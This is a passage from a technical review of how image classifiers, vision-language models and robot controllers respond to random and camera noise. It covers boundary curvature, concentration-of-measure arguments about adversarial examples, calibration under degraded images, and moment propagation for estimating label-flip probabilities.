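The same paper extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not bend too much. To measure the bend at a boundary point, one fits the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, does the same on the other side, and keeps the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. The theorem requires

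κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d),

and the distance within the subspace then lies between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times r√(d/m). The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class. Where three classes meet, the combined boundary has a sharp corner even in a linear classifier.

The ratio m/d appears because an attacker with fewer directions has to travel further. After a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius R has moved away from its flat approximation by about t²/(2R). Inside the subspace, t is about r√(d/m), so this shift is small compared with r only if r/R is well below 2m/d. For r = 0.3, this condition requires a radius of about 180 for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions and more than 225,000 for a single random line. The longest distance between any two 224 × 224 images is only 388. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about purely random noise in a real network,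 and the averages reported above don't cover subspaces with less than 1% of the dimensions.

Gaussian noise moves the image sideways in every direction at once, so for a gently curved boundary the sum of the curvatures in these directions matters more than the largest curvature. If the boundary bends towards the image, the sideways movement reduces the distance between them by about σ²/2 times that sum. With σ = 0.1 and 150,527 sideways directions, an average curvature of 0.0004 removes the whole distance of 0.3, and about half of all noisy images change label. If the boundary bends away from the image by the same amount, the distance doubles and the probability of a label change falls to one in a billion.

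Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where several classes met. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured curvature direction by direction near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two trained networks. Most directions were almost flat. The rest curved both ways, with stronger negative curvature, so the positive and negative curvatures would only partly cancel. Training seems to matter, because *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that some curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. Curvature also varies from place to place on the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), boundaries between two test images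 had a smaller mean curvature than boundaries between a test image and an attacked one.

All these measurements smooth the boundary to some degree. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its curvature is zero wherever it is defined.

### Inferring the nearest error from errors under noise

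Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flat-boundary formula in reverse. If noise of level σ causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at the distance

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, so the implied error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The certified radius of a smoothed classifier, which a later section covers, rests on the same formula.

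To test the inference, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which each test image reached a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps towards a wrong label and pulls the image back if it leaves the allowed set. Most results for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the predicted line. The prediction was furthest off for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose errors were further away than predicted. They searched only up to a distance of 1, so they could not test predictions beyond that.

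For single images, the predicted and measured distances matched less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were labeled "frog", and PGD found a "frog" at a distance of 0.159. The paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081, but the formula yields 0.115 at the stated rate (0.081 would correspond to 2.1%). For a photograph of a panda, the distance predicted from the rate of "miniature poodle" labels was 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class can be used to predict only the distance to that class, and another class may be much closer.

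When the boundary is not flat, the formula can also underestimate or overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier errs on a CIFAR-10 image exactly when the length of the noise vector exceeds 5.71. At σ = 0.1, that happens in about 1% of draws, so the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.23, but the nearest one is 5.71 away. Conversely, a very thin region of errors could come much closer to the image than 0.23, and random noise would almost never land in it.

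### Why a few errors can be close to everything

Whatever the shape of the boundary, if Gaussian noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is because, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets of errors with the same rate μ, the set beyond a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy furthest from an error. In the example with the 5.71 threshold, the clean image is far from any error, but half of its noisy copies are within 0.17 of one. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from a noisy copy to an error for five networks and found it already close to the largest value that the inequality allows.

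Several papers from 2018 apply similar reasoning to the images a classifier receives in use, before any noise is added. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set with a reasonable share of the probability.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows how a classifier's error rate limits the average distance to its nearest error. The classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a random point lies on. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies close to any equator. A polar cap that covers 1% of the surface begins 0.10 above the equator. Errors are furthest from the average point when they form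 a cap, so for any classifier that mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is about 0.10 or less. In general, the bound is proportional to Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of dimensions.

In one experiment, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random points, but projected gradient descent (PGD) found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to any data distribution that concentrates strongly enough.

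Two other arguments do not need the classifier to make any errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, and suppose the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube's volume. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within ε of another label with a probability of at least

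1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a misprint in the published theorem, which has 2π instead of π in the exponent. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and, by the formula, 99.3% of its images are within a distance of 1, at any resolution.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function generates each image from a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. If the function stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and no class holds more than half of the images, then more than 80% of images lie within 2L of a label change. After rescaling, a typical image has length √d, so 2L is small by comparison when d is large and the function is smooth. For CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100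 numbers, the theory predicts that perturbations of at most 10% of the image's length can change the labels of a quarter of images. The measured perturbation size for the same share of images was 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for one with adversarial training. The bound is thus 50 to 500 times too large to explain how easily these networks change their labels.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

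All these theorems assume that images spread widely through the space, and critics doubt that photographs do. A class that filled the cube evenly would consist almost entirely of random static. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can resist small perturbations only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes concentrated in this way can still lie close together.

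Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how tightly real classes are packed by fitting a box around each one. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The density U is then at least exp(λn), so the cube bound gives no information unless the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. At the lower resolution, this threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the full brightness range. Most actual attacks on their networks needed mean squared changes of about 0.0001 or less. The estimates of λ are rough because the researchers had only a few hundred photographs per class and filled out each box with at least 30,000 flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies, but only an enormous error in λ would make the bound informative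 for these attacks.

Two earlier results support this. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For a real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so the error rate alone does not explain why the errors were so close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

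The number of pixels alone does not explain this difference. Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the best achievable distance to a label change by b. The image's norm grows by the same factor, so the relative distance stays the same. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to attack, which they attribute at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

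In practice, however, higher resolution does make attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same photographs to several sizes and trained separate networks on each. For a ResNet-50 with adversarial training on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to flip 90% of correctly labelled images fell from 0.00024 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.00004 at 400 × 400. The L2 length of the change rose from 1.7 to 4.6, but the block-copying rule would have given 10.8. The extra pixels therefore made the network easier to fool relative to the size of the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not establish whether the images or the design of the networks caused this.

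## What camera noise does to labels and to reported confidence

Random noise has to be much larger than a worst-case perturbation to change a label, but ordinary noise is often large enough. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), Rodner, Simon and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and GoogLeNet) to distinguish 200 species of North American birds, and also trained AlexNet on 102 kinds of flowers. They then added noise to the test photographs. AlexNet labeled 87.0% of the flower photographs correctly when they were clean, but only 43.6% with Gaussian noise in the brightness of each pixel, at a standard deviation of 16 on the 0–255 scale (σ = 0.063 on the 0–1 scale). On the birds, setting 4% of the pixel values to zero lowered the accuracy of AlexNet and GoogLeNet by about 20 percentage points and that of VGG19 by about 10, though a person would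 hardly notice the change.

Brightness noise did more damage than independent noise in the red, green and blue values. It moves a pixel's three colour values up or down together, so their effects on the margin can add up, as with the banding noise described earlier.

A drop in accuracy is a lower limit on the number of changed labels, because some changes turn a wrong answer into another wrong answer or into the right one. Rodner and colleagues recorded both. When they mirrored the bird photographs left to right, AlexNet changed its label for 14% of them, but its accuracy stayed at 62.56%. Most later benchmarks report only accuracy.

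The best known benchmark for image corruption is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet photographs at graded severities. The noise can be Gaussian noise, shot noise or impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen values black or white. Large vision transformers now do well on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a family of transformers trained without labels and reported the best ImageNet-C result among the models it compared, but that result covers all the distortions together. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) tested noise separately, on the task of marking which pixels of a photograph someone has altered. The strongest level of Gaussian noise lowered the F1 score, which combines missed pixels and false alarms, only from 0.907 to 0.892.

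### Vision-language models and robot controllers

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In a multiple-choice test, the option it picks serves as the label. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 49 kinds of image change, including Gaussian, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise, each at three severities.

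The models often performed well under severe noise and badly when the image's geometry or resolution changed. Enlarging the image by resampling was among the most harmful changes on MMBench, a test of visual understanding, and the largest drop for any model was 34 percentage points. Mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered scores by 8 points on average. Turning the image upside down did more harm than all but three of the 42 graded changes at their highest severity, and none of those three was a form of noise.

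A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the model was hardly using the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% correctly with the image and 24.4% without it, so noise that made the image useless would lower its accuracy by only about 7 points. On MMBench the same model would lose 48 points, which makes its results there a better measure of perception.

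*VLM-RobustBench* fixes the random seed, so each image has one noisy version at each severity level. This makes the results repeatable, but estimating how likely noise is to change a particular image's label would require many noisy versions of that image.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models were fairly robust to many common distortions, but that noise was among those that affected them more. It also compared the models' internal representations with their written answers and found that damage to the representations did not fully carry over to the answers, so a model's answers can make its perception look more robust than it is.

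Noise does more harm when a model has to act on a whole stream of images. *StableVLA* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One set of its results, for Gaussian noise on the simulated LIBERO tasks, gives these success rates:

| LIBERO tasks | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
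| Goal | 97.2% | 90.6% | 67.8% | 41.8% |
| Spatial | 72.2% | 71.4% | 50.6% | 9.4% |
| Long | 93.2% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 3.4% |

Shot and impulse noise produced similar figures. Performance probably dropped first on the long tasks because they require several steps in a row. A controller that completes each of ten steps with probability 0.95 completes all ten only 60% of the time. But at the highest severity, performance also collapsed on the Spatial tasks while largely holding up on the Object tasks, so the effect of a given noise level depends heavily on what the robot has to see.

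### How a camera changes its own noise

All the experiments so far added noise to finished images. In a camera, the noise enters at the sensor, and the camera then processes it along with the picture.

Most colour sensors record a single colour at each pixel. The camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicking. If it computes a missing green value as the mean of four neighbours, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the new value has noise of standard deviation σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with each neighbour. Demosaicking therefore turns noise that was independent from pixel to pixel into small blotches.

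The tone curve can make dark pixels noisier than bright ones, reversing their order in the raw data. Cameras brighten shadows by raising the raw value, on a 0–1 scale, to a power of about 1/2.2. This multiplies the noise by roughly the slope of the curve, which is 0.45 at full brightness and 3.8 at 2% of it. If full brightness is 1,000 electrons, the noise in the first section's 1,000-electron pixel falls from 0.032 to 0.014, while the noise in its 20-electron pixel rises from 0.005 to 0.021.

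Denoising then removes most of the noise from smooth areas but less near edges, where smoothing could blur real detail. JPEG compression discards weak fine patterns in each block of 8 × 8 pixels, including weak noise. Shrinking the photograph to the network's input size averages out still more noise. If each new pixel is the mean of a 10 × 10 block with independent noise, σ falls by a factor of ten.

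The noise left in an image after processing and downsizing can be very small. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) compared simulated images with real ones and estimated that this noise had a standard deviation of less than half a brightness step in the real images. The noise that halved AlexNet's accuracy on flowers was more than 30 times as strong. Benchmarks that add Gaussian noise can therefore greatly exaggerate the noise a camera produces in good light. In dim light, the remaining noise is stronger and its pattern matters more.

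Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*, showed how much the noise's pattern can matter. They trained one denoising network on independent Gaussian noise and another on noise that had passed through a simulated camera. On real phone JPEGs, the first failed to recognise the noise. The second did better by 3 decibels, which corresponds to half the mean squared error, and simulating the demosaicking and denoising steps was important to this gain. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because a denoiser has to model the noise itself, while a classifier only has to keep its label.

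The first-order variance gᵀΣg shows when the noise's spatial pattern matters to a classifier. If the gradient g is not particularly aligned with the noise, this variance is close to ‖g‖² times the average noise variance per pixel, however the noise is correlated. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derived a result of this kind for noise that depends on the image, and the result predicted a deep network's behaviour fairly accurately. But if the network responds mainly to broad patches of colour, blotchy noise changes its margin more than independent noise of the same σ. Blotchy noise has less effect on a network that relies on fine texture.

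Simulations can allow for this by adding the noise to the raw data, before in-camera processing. *Rawgment* (2022) does this with a Gaussian whose variance depends on the signal, and it accounts for the noise already present in the original photograph. *SNIC* (2025) calibrated such noise models for sensors ranging from phones to professional cameras. Its dataset has 30 scenes per sensor, each with raw and processed versions at a range of ISO settings, which control the amplification of the sensor signal. Much current work still uses the simpler method of adding noise to the finished image. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), for example, adds independent Gaussian noise to every test image.

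### Tests with raw data and controlled cameras

In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a camera to test vision-language-action models, which control robots. They converted rendered scenes to raw-like data, then varied exposure, sensor noise, colour, contrast and bit depth one at a time, keeping the scene and the robot unchanged. The models tolerated mild noise once brightness was restored, but their success rates fell quickly from moderate noise onward. Of the five factors, exposure had the largest effect and bit depth the smallest. The models were stable down to three bits per colour value, or eight brightness levels.

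Changes in lighting combined several of these effects. With standard image processing, the controller PI-0.5 completed 96.75% of LIBERO tasks in normal light, 59.55% in low light and 3.60% in extreme low light. Noise cannot be the only cause, because success also fell in overexposed scenes, where the signal is strong, to 75.95% and then 21.75%. Liu and colleagues combined six consecutive raw frames into one denoised frame and trained a small network to choose its exposure, colour and contrast settings. With the controller unchanged, success rose to 89.20% in low light and 38.72% in extreme low light, so part of the low-light failure comes from the processing between the sensor and the network.

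Noise is also hard to separate from exposure in experiments with physical cameras. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES. The researchers showed 1,000 test pictures on a monitor and photographed each with the room lights on and off. They used 27 manual settings, which combined three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds and three apertures. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

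These photographs contain real noise after real processing, but the camera settings change more than the noise. The light reaching the sensor falls 2,560-fold between the slowest shutter with the widest aperture and the fastest shutter with the narrowest. The ISO values span only a 64-fold range and can't offset this, so many of the images are too dark or too bright. *Towards Controllable Real Image Denoising with Camera Parameters* (2025) notes that a long exposure collects more light but can heat the sensor, which adds thermal noise. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) found that the best settings for a recognition model differed drastically from one scene to another, so no fixed setting will be the safest everywhere.

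ImageNet-ES also contains five automatic exposures of each picture under each lighting condition. Such repeats measure the flip probability almost directly, but five are too few for a rare event. If the label changes in 2.3% of captures, the chance of seeing a change in five captures is only 11%.

### One softmax output and many noisy captures

A perception module in use normally receives one noisy image and reports one set of softmax probabilities, which might include 73% for "pedestrian". That probability can be far from the fraction of new photographs of the same scene that would get the same label. For the clean two-pixel image, the softmax probability of A is 73%, but 97.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25 keep the label A. Rescaling the logits would change the softmax probability but not the fraction of copies that keep the label.

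The softmax output also varies from one capture to the next. In roughly two thirds of the noisy copies, it lies between 62% and 82%. The noise level σ is not an input to the network, so none of these values depends on it directly.

In *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, Pitas and Arbel (2024) estimated the confidence of commercial classifiers that return a label without any probabilities. They sent the classifier several altered copies of an image and counted how often it returned the original label. They also worked out when the classifier's confidence can be calculated from that frequency.

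Suppose that there are two classes and that the noise changes the margin by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s. If the clean margin is m, the share of noisy copies that keep the label is q = Φ(m/s), so m = sΦ⁻¹(q). With two classes, the softmax probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · Φ⁻¹(q))).

To first order, s is σ times the length of the margin's gradient. For the two-pixel image, s = 0.5 and q = 0.977, so Φ⁻¹(q) is 2 and p is 73%, as expected.

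Someone who sees only labels cannot calculate s, which measures how much noise moves the margin, so Pitas and Arbel replaced it in the formula with one constant for all images, fitted on a validation set. This works only if noise moves the margin by similar amounts for every image. For example, if s is 0.5 for one image and 2 for another, both can keep their label in 97.7% of noisy copies while their softmax probabilities are 73% and 98%.

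The formula also assumes that the noise in the margin is Gaussian. A more general version allows any known distribution with a mean of zero, but the mean can still differ slightly from zero. In the two-pixel network, units that switch lower the average margin by 0.013. With more than two classes, the method considers only the two most probable ones.

Pitas and Arbel measured both violations. Under Gaussian noise, the spread of the margin varied more between images than under rotations, and the margin's distribution was lopsided, especially on CIFAR-10. This affected the quality of the confidence estimates, which they judged by the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, claiming 100% confidence every time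 gave an ECE of 0.316. Ten Gaussian copies per image reduced it to 0.205, and ten rotated copies to 0.047. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with only two copies per image, the ECE was 0.147 when always claiming 100% confidence, 0.143 with Gaussian copies and 0.128 with rotated copies.

They then measured the lopsided distribution on CIFAR-10 and used it for CIFAR-100 in place of the Gaussian. The ECE of a MobileNet fell from 0.165 to 0.010. But its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.706 to 0.538, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so the low ECE here is little evidence that the confidence can be used to find mistakes.

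### Calibration under noise

A calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration differs from label stability, since a network can give the same wrong answer to every noisy copy of an image. High confidence does not guarantee stability. Rodner and colleagues looked for the bird photographs whose top score varied most under very weak noise (a standard deviation of one brightness step). The networks had classified the clean versions of these photographs with high confidence. Many showed birds with little contrast, whereas the least sensitive photographs often had distinctive colour patterns.

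When noise lowers a model's accuracy, its confidence must fall by the same amount for it to stay calibrated. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested this by asking GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence along with each answer. The images had Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities. Expected calibration error rose with severity, and the models were overconfident throughout. GPT-4 Vision was the best calibrated. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results no longer describe leading systems.

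*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) studied two open models with about 2 billion parameters each. It compared the confidence the models stated with the confidence computed from their internals, for the same answers to the same degraded images. The internal confidence carried information about errors that the stated confidence lacked. The paper also argues for AUROC over ECE when a model states nearly the same confidence every time, because a constant value may be well calibrated on average without separating right answers from wrong ones.

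Work on CLIP image encoders offers a possible reason why internal confidence changes as images degrade. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, as distortions get worse, the vectors for different images move closer together, both within a class and between classes. If the classes move closer together, the gap between their scores tends to shrink, which lowers softmax confidence. A confidence value that the model writes as text has no such direct link to the scores.

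### Telling the network how noisy its input is

A camera can often estimate its own noise level fairly well from the light and the ISO setting, so one could give the network that estimate. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, built networks with two inputs, one for the image and one for the standard deviation of each pixel. They expected a network that used the second input to become less confident as the stated noise increased.

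They tested an ordinary network and several approximations to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. MC-Dropout switches off random units each time the network runs, MC-DropConnect switches off random weights, and both compare the outputs across runs. Flipout learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight in the chosen layers. The ensemble consists of five ordinary networks trained from different random starting points.

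On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, every network was trained at a noise level of 0.1 and tested at levels from 0 to 0.3. Only the ensemble and Flipout became less confident as the stated noise rose. The same was true on Two Moons, a toy problem with two numbers per example, when training used a single noise level. When training used several levels, most of the networks learned to ignore the stated noise and reported high confidence at every level.

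The experiment's design explains much of this. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich kept the image in the first input clean and changed only the second input, the stated noise level. A higher stated level therefore never made the image harder to recognise during training, so training did not push the networks to lower their confidence in response. The ensemble's confidence may have fallen only because its five members disagreed about unfamiliar inputs. A stricter test would also add noise of the stated strength to the image and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

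### When later steps rely on the label

In many systems, a program applies fixed rules to the labels, and those rules determine how much harm a wrong label does. In Chen, Vergari and Zhao's system (*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, 2026), a vision-language model identifies the objects in an image, and a logical circuit then applies the rules of the task exactly. To measure how errors spread, the researchers left out the vision model, flipped each correct label with probability p, and ran the circuit on the result. They repeated this five times at each value of p.

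The four tasks were adding two handwritten numbers, finding the exclusive-or (XOR) of a row of binary digits, checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour, and choosing safe driving actions from 21 labels for a dashcam image. With no flips, every answer was right. As p increased, answer accuracy fell along with the share of images whose labels were all correct, but never below that share, because the circuit makes no errors of its own.

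How far the answers stay above that limit depends on the rule. XOR gives 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1, so a single wrong digit always changes the answer and two wrong digits cancel out. With three digits and p = 0.1, all the labels are correct in (1 − p)³ = 73% of cases. The answer is correct in

(1 + (1 − 2p)³) / 2 = 76%

of cases. With seven digits these figures fall to 48% and 60%.

The differences between tasks are larger in the full system, which uses a vision model instead of random flips. With seven coloured shapes per image, the model identified every object correctly in 62% of images, but the circuit's answer was right in 92%. One clear mismatch settles that question, so errors about the other shapes often don't change the answer. When the task was to add two seven-digit numbers, both figures were 52%, because almost any misread digit makes the sum wrong. Small error rates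 also add up over long lists of labels. If each of the 21 dashcam labels is wrong 1% of the time, 19% of images have at least one wrong label.

The random flips were independent, but camera noise affects all the objects in an image at once, so real errors may occur together. Suppose all three binary digits are misread in 10% of images and none are misread in the rest. Each digit still has an error rate of 10%, but the XOR answer is then correct 90% of the time instead of 76%. The error rate of each label is therefore not enough to predict the error rate of the system.

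Passing on probabilities instead of firm labels can soften these errors. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, gave a robot planner a confidence for each relation between objects, such as "the red block is on the blue one", and let it take a closer look when confidence was low. In simulated block-stacking, the extra looks raised the success rate by 4.7 to 10.0%, depending on the difficulty of the scene. Their guarantee that the planner will reach its goal depends on how well calibrated the confidences are, so a network that stays confident on noisy images would undermine that guarantee.

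## Computing the spread of the outputs from the spread of the inputs

The first-order rule becomes inaccurate when noise switches ReLU units on or off. Moment propagation corrects for this by averaging each unit's response over the noise as it passes a mean and a covariance through the network, layer by layer. One pass gives an approximate mean and covariance for the logits without running the network on noisy images.

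### The algorithm

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give a general form of the algorithm, versions of which go back to at least 1999. The starting mean is the clean image, and the starting covariance is that of the pixel noise. The algorithm then repeats three steps for each layer:

1. Replace the mean μ with Wμ + b and the covariance Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact, whatever the distribution of the noise.
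2. Assume that the result has a Gaussian distribution with this mean and covariance.
3. Under that assumption, compute the mean and covariance of the activation function's outputs, and pass them to the next layer.

Suppose the input to a ReLU unit has mean μ and standard deviation s. Write φ for the density of a standard normal variable, with Φ as before. The unit's output then has

mean = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s)

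variance = (μ² + s²)Φ(μ/s) + μsφ(μ/s) − mean².

Φ(μ/s) is the probability that the unit is on. If μ is many times larger than s, the unit is nearly always on, and the formulas give a mean of about μ and a variance of about s². If μ is far below zero, both are close to zero. At μ = 0, the mean is 0.40s and the variance is 0.34s², whereas the first-order rule can only give a variance of s² or zero.

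In the two-pixel network at σ = 0.25, the inputs to the two units have means of 1.5 and 0.5, both with s = 0.354. The first unit is almost always on, so its output keeps a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.125. The second is on in 92% of draws, and its output has a mean of 0.513 and a variance of 0.109. The noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated, so the variances add. The margin therefore has a mean of 0.987 and a standard deviation of √0.234 = 0.483, and the estimated flip probability is

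Φ(−0.987 / 0.483) = 2.05%.

The true value is 2.28%. The mean and standard deviation are exact here because a weighted sum of Gaussian pixel noise is Gaussian and the network has only one layer of ReLUs. The error therefore comes entirely from treating the margin as Gaussian when converting its mean and standard deviation to a probability.

### Good in the bulk, wrong in the tail

As long as the first unit is on, the margin equals the smaller of 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. It therefore rises more slowly than it falls, and its distribution has a longer tail on the low side. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it cannot match both sides:

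| Event | True probability | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above 1 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| Margin above 2 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Margin below 0 | 2.28% | 2.05% |

The fit is close in the middle of the output distribution, where most draws fall. It is worse in the tails, where label changes happen unless the image is near the decision boundary.

Moment propagation does better at (0.6, 0.7), the image for which the first-order rule gave 0.012% when the true value is 0.25%. The second unit's input has a mean of −0.1, so the unit is off in the clean image but on in 39% of noise draws. Averaging over the noise lowers the margin's mean from 1.3 to 1.203 and raises its standard deviation from 0.354 to 0.393. The estimate rises to 0.11%, which is still less than half the true value.

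The relative error of moment propagation at this image grows as the noise decreases. At σ = 0.125, about one noisy copy in 90 million changes label. Moment propagation gives one in 85 billion, which is too low by a factor of about 900.

The usual defence of the Gaussian assumption in a deep network is the central limit theorem, because each unit adds up many noisy values and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Wright and colleagues cite Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2019), who observed that the theorem loosely justifies the assumption at the widths and under the conditions typical of practical networks. However, the theorem describes the middle of the distribution better than the tails. For example, a logit that adds the outputs of 100 independent ReLU units, each with an input of mean zero, exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations with a probability of 2.7%, against 2.3% for a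 Gaussian. At four standard deviations, the probabilities are 0.012% and 0.003%, so the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of nearly four. Units in a real network share noise from the same pixels, and a sum of correlated values can be further from Gaussian than a sum of independent ones.

### The covariance between units

The next layer adds up the units' outputs, so the algorithm also needs the covariance of each pair. Wright and colleagues derived an exact series for it. If the inputs to units i and j are Gaussian with correlation ρ, their outputs zᵢ and zⱼ have the covariance

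Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₖ (ρᵏ/k!) · (sᵢᵏ ∂ᵏE[zᵢ]/∂μᵢᵏ) · (sⱼᵏ ∂ᵏE[zⱼ]/∂μⱼᵏ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here E[zᵢ] is the mean output of unit i, and the derivatives measure how that mean responds to a shift in the unit's input. For a ReLU, the first derivative is Φ(μ/s), the probability that the unit is on, so the first term is the covariance of the two inputs multiplied by this probability for each unit. The second term is (ρ²/2) · sᵢφ(μᵢ/sᵢ) · sⱼφ(μⱼ/sⱼ), which is large only when both units are close to switching. Setting i = j and ρ = 1 gives the variance.

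The series works for any activation function that acts on each unit separately and whose mean output has the required derivatives. One such function is the GELU, which many transformers use and which is similar to the ReLU but smooth. Computing the first k terms for n units takes a number of operations proportional to kn².

The first few terms of the series are usually enough. Wright and colleagues compared the series with numerical integration for two ReLU units with s = 1 and ρ = 0.5, varying both means from −5 to 5. With these settings, the covariance of two fully active units is 0.5. The first term alone was wrong by at most 0.020, and four terms by at most 0.0004. An earlier approximation by Wu and colleagues was wrong by up to 0.116.

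Equal noise in both pixels leaves the two units uncorrelated, so the two-pixel example did not need the series. Under the shot-and-read noise model of the first section, x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.25 and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives the units a correlation of 0.22. The first term of the series gives a covariance of 0.021 between the logits. The estimated flip probability is then 0.55%, compared with a true value of 0.62%. Omitting the covariance raises the estimate to 1.2%, because noise that raises both logits equally does not change the margin but is then counted as if it did.

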